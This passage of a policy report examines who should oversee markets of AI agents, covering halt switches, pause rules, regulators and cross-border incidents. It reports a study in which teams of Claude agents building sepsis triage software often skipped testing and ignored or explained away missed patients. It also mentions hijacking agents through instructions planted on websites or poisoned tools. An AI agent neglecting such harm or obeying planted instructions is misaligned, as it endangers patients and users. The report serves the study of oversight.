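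Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in October on the AI industry's preparations for the worst case. But there is no public sign that developers, cloud companies and tool directories have practised a halt together.

### Emergency teams that can't give orders

The nearest working model comes from computer security. In November 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. Some sites disconnected to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the fixes that experts were emailing. Within weeks the US Defense Department's research agency funded a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, the first computer emergency response team. Governments, companies and universities have since created hundreds more.

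These teams mostly have no power over the companies they help. When a researcher reports a flaw in a widely used program, the Carnegie Mellon team contacts the affected suppliers privately and helps them agree on a fix. It normally publishes the flaw after 45 days, whether or not they have finished. A supplier can ignore the team, but its customers will still learn about the flaw.

In 2009 a much larger effort took on Conficker, a worm that had infected millions of computers. Each day the infected machines calculated a new set of web addresses and checked them for orders. Researchers worked out the formula, and a group that included Microsoft, security firms and ICANN registered or blocked the addresses before the worm's makers could use them. The makers then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, spread over more than 100 countries' domains. The group persuaded the registries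 to block those too, although it couldn't compel them. It largely kept the makers from controlling the infected machines, but had much less success getting owners to clean them.

A team for agents could work similarly. When one company found a poisoned tool, the team would send the tool's digital fingerprint to every directory and model provider, and each would decide whether to block it. Speed would be the hard part, because the Conficker group had weeks to prepare for the new version, while the instruction in the example reaches a million agents in twenty minutes. The members would have to agree beforehand on who sends an alert, how others check that it is genuine and what each does on receiving it. Reid and colleagues recommend a joint response plan of this sort for companies whose agents share an environment.

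Voluntary coordination also depends on shared interests. Hardly any company wants a worm on its network, but two hundred sellers who profit from inflated prices don't want to cooperate. An overseer would need binding powers over them, like those of a grid coordinator.

### What a halt could break

Hospitals and payment systems may come to rely on the same models as the agents that an overseer wants to stop. If a hospital's agent reorders medicines and its model provider shuts down at 2 a.m., the staff may not notice until a shelf is empty. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses in general. The bill would make the department consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. Limits set in advance would give more protection. They could require an overseer to try slowing a service before stopping it,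 and let the hospital's agent keep ordering listed medicines from known suppliers. Exempting everything a hospital's agents do would be too broad, because an attacker could then route a harmful instruction through them.

Agents may also rush to act before a limit takes effect, as some investors do before a trading halt. If a warehouse stops taking bookings at 90% full, a haulier's agent has a reason to grab extra slots at 85%. A cap on each owner, such as two unpaid slots at any time, would remove that reason, but only if the warehouse can tell which agents share an owner.

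A central switch would attract attackers, who could use a stolen password to stop a whole market. One protection is to require two of three keyholders to approve a halt. If each keyholder has a 90% chance of being reachable within five minutes, at least two will be reachable 97% of the time, compared with 81% if two particular people had to approve. Designers must also choose what happens when the switch breaks. OpenAI's Control Room stops model output if it goes down, which is sensible for research. In a market that hospitals depend on, the same design would let an attacker who couldn't forge a halt order stop the market by crashing the switch, so it would be better for agents there to continue under reduced limits.

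Officials could misuse the powers too, for instance by suspending the agents of a newspaper that criticizes them or of a rival's business. Internet shutdowns show how an emergency power can outlast the emergency. After India's government cut off the internet in Kashmir in 2019, the country's Supreme Court ruled that indefinite shutdowns were unlawful and that the authorities must publish their orders. The government later limited each order to 15 days. Yet in 2023 the state of Manipur kept mobile internet off for months by issuing one short order after another.

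Automatic expiry therefore needs a limit on renewals or a rule that only a court can grant them. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar limit. In a crisis, the Commission can require very large platforms to take special measures for up to three months and can extend them by at most three more. The American bill provides for court review but contains no expiry date.

It also includes no compensation for mistaken halts. If nobody pays for them, an overseer has little reason to avoid them, but if the overseer has to pay, it may hesitate when it should act. A fund paid for by the market's users would avoid both problems. Suppose a marketplace with $10 billion of annual sales has twenty mistaken halts a year, each costing its users $50,000. A 0.01% levy on sales would raise the $1 million needed to compensate them, and would add about seven cents to the price of the $680 printer. Deployers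 that had caused a halt would receive nothing.

### Which halts should be automatic?

A person can consider context that a preset rule leaves out, such as a public holiday that explains a surge in orders. But there are too many interactions for people to check them all in advance. Tomašev and colleagues propose a sandbox economy in which people verify what agents do before it affects the outside world. Checking 100 million actions a day at five seconds each would take more than 17,000 people working eight-hour days.

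Whether a pause should be automatic or left to a human depends largely on how fast the harm grows. Suppose each agent reached by the doubling instruction costs its owner $10, and a short pause costs the marketplace's users $50,000. An automatic pause after ten minutes would limit the damage to about $10,000, while a human decision after twenty minutes would let it reach $10.5 million. The automatic rule would be worthwhile even with 200 false pauses for every real one. It could not sensibly act much earlier, because the 32 agents affected after five minutes might look like an ordinary fluctuation.

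The calculation leaves out some risks. Users who see 200 false pauses may start ignoring the system or find ways around it. If every platform uses the same trigger and the same data, one faulty feed could also pause them all at once. Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that layers of defence combine into strong protection only if they tend to fail for different reasons.

Automatic rules suit pauses that are short and easy to undo. A marketplace could automatically slow or pause trading for ten minutes, then resume unless a named person extended the halt and recorded why. Only a person should be able to permanently withdraw a tool or reverse a completed sale. Everyone involved would also need to know whether to follow the automatic rule or the person when the two conflict, which the two crews that collided over Überlingen did not know.

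An overseer does not need an automatic halt when sellers' agents slowly learn to charge 10% too much. If customers overpay by $1 million a year, a week of deliberation costs them about $19,000. A mistaken order could force honest sellers to cut their prices, so the overseer should use that week to hear from the sellers.

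## Who should hold the role?

Somebody has to hold that hearing and decide whether the sellers' prices are too high. It could be one of the companies that run the agents and marketplaces, an industry body, an existing regulator, a new public agency or an international organisation. Governments could also leave the job unfilled, as they mostly do now.

### Companies that already have the data

Large platforms and developers could start immediately. Without a new law, Meta already has records of its own shopping agent's orders, and a marketplace can suspend a seller in seconds. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan expects private firms to build most of the systems and protocols that agents need. People prefer an agent they can control, so its maker has a reason to offer spending limits and a way to undo mistakes. Websites have a reason to recognise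 honest agents because they want to keep out spam without turning away customers.

These incentives work only if customers notice when something is wrong. In a test called Project Deal, Anthropic had Claude agents buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees, some of whom had a stronger model than others. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) recounts that in two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. Yet employees with the weaker model rated their deals as almost exactly as fair as the others did. They had no reason to complain because they didn't know what a better agent would have got them.

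A platform may also profit from the harm. Suppose a marketplace takes 15% of every sale and has $1 billion of sales a year at competitive prices. If sellers' agents learn to charge 10% more and customers keep buying the same amount, the marketplace earns an extra $15 million, which it would lose by fixing the problem. Cheated customers, however, demand refunds and may leave, so the same marketplace could be very good at catching fraud and still ignore high prices.

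Chan warns that a company could also favour itself by secretly exempting some agents from its bot checks, or by letting preferred agents make more requests than others. *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* (Csernatoni, 2026) argues that AI companies keep considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which outsiders examine them. For example, the White House accord that six of these companies signed in September leaves audits to their own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties, according to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026).

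### What an industry body could add

An industry body could combine the companies' partial views, and its staff would understand the technology. Chan notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, has already helped its members agree to share some information. But the electricity industry's voluntary organisation could not enforce its own rules. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has more power because most brokers must join it and the SEC backs it.

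A voluntary body has little power over companies that don't join. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) compare agents to a hundred fishing boats whose crews are warned about whales. Ninety crews turn back, but ten carry on and return with a catch, so fewer may turn back next time. Bariach and Law want as much investment in the conditions and incentives under which agents meet as in making each family of agents behave well. For the boats, that could mean fining the ten crews or stopping the fish market from buying their catch. An industry body could do the equivalent for agents only if the main payment companies and marketplaces refused to deal with agents that broke its rules, and competition law might forbid them from agreeing to do so.

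People who use no agent would have no vote in such a body either. Baronchelli cites experiments by Laurito and colleagues in which language models tended to prefer products and academic papers that other language models had described. Someone who writes a job application unaided could lose out because of that preference, even if they were not a customer of any member company.

### Existing regulators and a new agency

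Sector regulators already have legal powers, and the law defines the harms they should prevent. The FCA knows what a bank must report and can punish a bank that refuses. But agents cross the boundaries between regulators' remits, and sometimes a single company's products do too. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, could investigate whether the social network X had dealt with the risk that its users would encounter illegal AI-generated images. Reed and colleagues point out that it had no power to investigate how the standalone Grok service created such images.

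They also describe how legal duties accumulate. An EU bank that uses AI for credit scoring has to satisfy data protection law, the AI Act, financial rules, consumer credit law and equality law, which require it to answer incompatible questions about the same system. Four UK regulators, including Ofcom and the FCA, coordinate their work on digital services through a forum. The forum can help them share information, but it doesn't make any of them responsible for a harm outside all four remits.

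A new public agency could have a duty to look across sectors and protect people who have no contract with any AI company. Chan thinks the case for government is strongest for risks to the whole system, because customers rarely choose an agent based on those risks. In his example, several businesses manage their stock with one company's agent. An attacker could plant an instruction on a supplier's website and hijack all their agents. Each business would want to protect itself but would gain little by paying to protect the others.

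Chan nevertheless does not yet see a case for major government intervention. He would have consumer agencies test new agents, cybersecurity agencies help organisations find weaknesses, and statistics agencies measure how widely businesses use agents. If private systems were failing, governments could regulate companies, set up new institutions, or bring companies together to write standards. He warns that governments may lack the technical skill to build these systems, that users may fear surveillance, and that lobbying could weaken the result.

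OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated the same intrusion separately for a week, which is some evidence of such a failure. It supports the mildest of Chan's responses, bringing companies together, and perhaps a rule requiring them to compare records after an incident. It is weak evidence for an agency with powers over every agent, because OpenAI could have prevented the intrusion by acting on its own alarms.

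### Lessons from the law of the sea

Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, who work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, suggest that countries cooperate as they do on shipping. They would build on the Council of Europe's AI treaty and the Hiroshima process, an international effort on AI led by the OECD, and want Europe to go first. An international body would suit agents better than it would suit most products, because an agent can deal with companies on three continents within a minute.

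Shipping also shows how slow treaties can be. Governments took nine years to negotiate the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. They adopted it in 1982, but it came into force only in 1994, and the United States still hasn't joined. Shipowners can register their vessels in countries with lax rules, and an agent's operator could move to such a country even more easily. Ports partly make up for this by inspecting visiting ships and detaining unsafe ones, whatever flag they fly. Marketplaces and payment companies could do the same with agents, which would give a country some control over foreign agents without waiting for a treaty.

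### Managing without an overseer

Waiting for a disaster before filling the role would do much more harm once most businesses and households depend on agents for their shopping and payments. There is still a respectable case for waiting, because agents place very few online orders and an institution can be created after a disaster, as the first computer emergency response team was after the Morris worm of 1988. *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) estimates that the worm affected some 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. But most businesses and households were not yet online, which limited the harm.

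Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, objects to the idea of oversight at this scale. He thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and he would outlaw large swarms. He is probably right that nobody can follow everything that 10,000 agents do, but an overseer can count switches between energy suppliers without doing so. A ban would also miss the harm that most needs an overseer, because two hundred sellers with one pricing agent each would comply with it and could still keep prices too high.

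### A single sovereign or several

Baronchelli, who worked on the naming-game experiments, would prefer different institutions to hold different powers, as they do in financial markets. He rejects Thomas Hobbes's remedy for disorder, which was for people to submit to one sovereign, but borrows his account of representation, in which a person who authorises an agent to make a deal is bound by that deal. When thousands of agents bargain, however, they also settle on going prices and standard terms, which nobody authorised. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to end up governing their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them.

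He also offers a test: whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced can reach someone with the authority to put it right. The buyer of an overpriced printer currently can't, since even a competition authority is unlikely to open a case over one sale. If the powers were divided, the marketplace might have to report its prices, the authority would judge them and the payment network would issue refunds. But each could wait for the others to act, or two of them could give opposite orders, as the controller and TCAS did over Überlingen. Somebody would have to decide in advance whose order takes precedence.

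*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) puts more weight on the design of the market itself. One idea is to give every user's agent the same amount of a special currency to bid with for scarce resources. Suppose that, at the warehouse where hauliers' agents reserved ten loading slots each, every haulier received 100 credits a week and a slot cost at least 20. An agent could no longer afford ten slots, and booking even one it didn't need would leave it fewer credits for slots it needed later in the week.

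They also propose credentials that carry an agent's reputation. A marketplace would sign a statement that a seller's agent had completed its past deals, the agent would store it, and a new buyer's agent could check the signature. Regulators could revoke the credentials of an agent that cheated, and might even outlaw dealings with unregistered agents, so owners would have something to lose if their agents misbehaved.

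Such a market still needs an overseer to issue the currency, stop one haulier from registering as five, and decide when to revoke a credential. Tomašev and colleagues say that markets can work alongside central oversight, and propose automated overseers that flag suspicious activity, automated systems that can place temporary holds, and human experts for the hardest cases. They concede that more capable agents may still bid better, and that people without agents would need some other way to be heard.

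They would also change the law so that a coordinated group of agents counts as one accountable entity, much as a company does. That could help a victim who cannot tell which agent was at fault. But unlike a company, the group has no assets of its own, so any damages would have to come from the agents' owners, who may never have heard of one another. It is also unclear how the law would apply to sellers' agents that never coordinated on purpose.

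### Who gains, who pays and who gets captured

| Candidate | Reason to watch | Likely funding | Who could capture it | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform or developer | To cut losses that it bears itself | Its customers | Its owners already control it | Wherever it does business |
| Industry body | To protect the industry's reputation | Its members | The largest members | As far as its members' contracts |
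| Sector regulator | To carry out an existing duty | Taxpayers or regulated firms | Firms in the sector | Usually one country |
| New public agency | To carry out a new duty and justify its budget | Taxpayers or a levy | The largest providers, or the government of the day | Usually one country |
| International body | To serve the states that created it | Member states | The states that pay most | Every state that consents |
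| No overseer | None | Victims bear the cost | – | – |

The first column supports giving the role to a public body when the harm falls on outsiders. But a public agency has its own bias, because it can justify a bigger budget by finding more problems, so someone else should check its findings for false alarms.

Companies may also avoid looking for harm in case they find it. Reed and colleagues explain that a firm that barely monitors its AI can plead ignorance, while one that monitors carefully creates evidence against itself. If a bank finds bias through monitoring that the FCA requires, the same finding could show that it has broken the EU's AI Act and data protection law. An overseer that depends on companies' reports has to make reporting safer for them than staying silent, for example by lowering penalties for those that report promptly. Full immunity would go too far, since a company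 could then escape all liability for harm it caused by reporting it.

Agents don't yet buy enough for a levy on their purchases to fund the role. A 0.1% levy on the $20 million of agents' orders that Stripe recorded between Black Friday and Cyber Monday would have raised $20,000, less than one analyst's annual salary. For the next few years, the money would have to come from an existing regulator's budget or from fees on the large AI companies.

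Fees could leave the overseer dependent on one provider. If providers paid in proportion to their share of orders on Forter's network, Meta would supply 53% of the overseer's budget and could seriously harm it by disputing the bill. A law could fix the fee for several years at a time and give the payers no say over the budget or the choice of director.

Money also shapes what people know about the subject. *Virtual Agent Economies* comes from a team that works mostly at Google DeepMind, and Microsoft funded Reed and colleagues' research. These ties don't make the work wrong, and Reed and colleagues argue that regulation should cover AI suppliers, which Microsoft may not welcome. But an overseer that relied on these companies for research, data and staff would struggle to notice risks they had missed.

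### What changed when one agent was in charge of safety

When several bodies share the work, each may assume that a problem is another's responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in teams of AI agents. In the main task, agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

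The software could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost, and the researchers compared a single agent's choices with a team's.

Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. The manager split the software into eight parts and gave one to each programmer. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and at most about five for the other two models. But in a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had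 the smallest gap, at three points.

The researchers used another Claude model to search the agents' records for signs of lost responsibility. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished sepsis software on real data, so they often didn't discover that it was missing patients. When they did, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents ignored the problem, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the software, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to about four points.

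Having agents review one another's work did little to close the gap, and so did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only some models. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points on average, though the effect was uneven on two of the models. The most reliable remedy combined the safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager, and raised the share by 32 percentage points.

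This evidence is only suggestive for institutions. The agents shared a goal, a model and a workspace, the safety lead could open every file, and nobody lost money when it fixed one. An overseer of two hundred sellers would need records from companies that profit from the harm, and those companies would fight its orders in court. The researchers also tested only Claude models, and loss of responsibility explained the gap less clearly in the news task.

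The result counts against simply telling every regulator to "consider" AI agents, which resembles the instruction that failed with the programmers. But it doesn't show that giving someone the title of coordinator is enough. MISO was the named coordinator in Ohio in 2003, but unlike the safety lead, it had neither a view of the whole system nor clear authority to act.

### One compromised tool in three countries

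A central overseer and a federation of national overseers would handle the same incident differently. For example, a Canadian company might run a free tool that businesses' AI agents in Canada, Germany and Japan use to look up suppliers' bank details before paying invoices. An attacker could break into the tool and make it return the attacker's account number for a small share of requests.

On an ordinary day, banks in each country receive about four reports of misdirected payments from the tool's users, mostly because a supplier has changed banks. The attack adds four more in each country, so a German overseer would receive eight. If reports arrive independently, eight or more would arrive by chance about once every three weeks, so the overseer might reasonably wait another day. The three countries together have 24 reports instead of the usual 12, which would happen by chance only about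 once every two years.

Under the central design, one international overseer receives all the reports and sees the total of 24. National overseers could get the same total on the same day by keeping their own files and exchanging only a daily count for each tool. They would need to identify the tool in the same way and agree on what counts as a misdirected payment. The shared index of drone flights works similarly.

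The designs differ more in how they would stop the tool. The central overseer could order every directory and payment company in the three countries to block it, if all three had passed laws making its orders binding. In the federation, Canada could order the operator to take the tool offline, which would protect everyone. If Canada hesitated, Germany and Japan could still tell their own directories and payment companies to block it.

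If each misdirected payment is worth $5,000, a two-day delay in Japan would cost Japanese businesses $40,000, which is bearable. A mistaken order from the central overseer would cut off honest users in all three countries, while a mistaken German block would affect only Germany. The federation therefore looks better for a slow harm like this. But if the tool were spreading an instruction that doubled its reach every minute, two days would be far too long, and the countries would need a joint halt that a single country could trigger for all three.

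The three countries would also need to know who was in charge. They could borrow the North American grid coordinators' rule that whoever identifies an emergency leads the response. Germany could then lead if it noticed the problem first. Each country could write the rule into its own law, as Quebec did with the American grid standards, so they wouldn't have to create an international agency first.

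A German bakery that had paid the attacker could complain to the German overseer, which would ask Canada for the tool's records. That would pass Baronchelli's test more easily than sending the bakery to a distant international office, although neither overseer could promise to recover the money. If the operator moved the tool to a country outside the arrangement, the three members could keep it out of their markets, as ports turn away unsafe ships.
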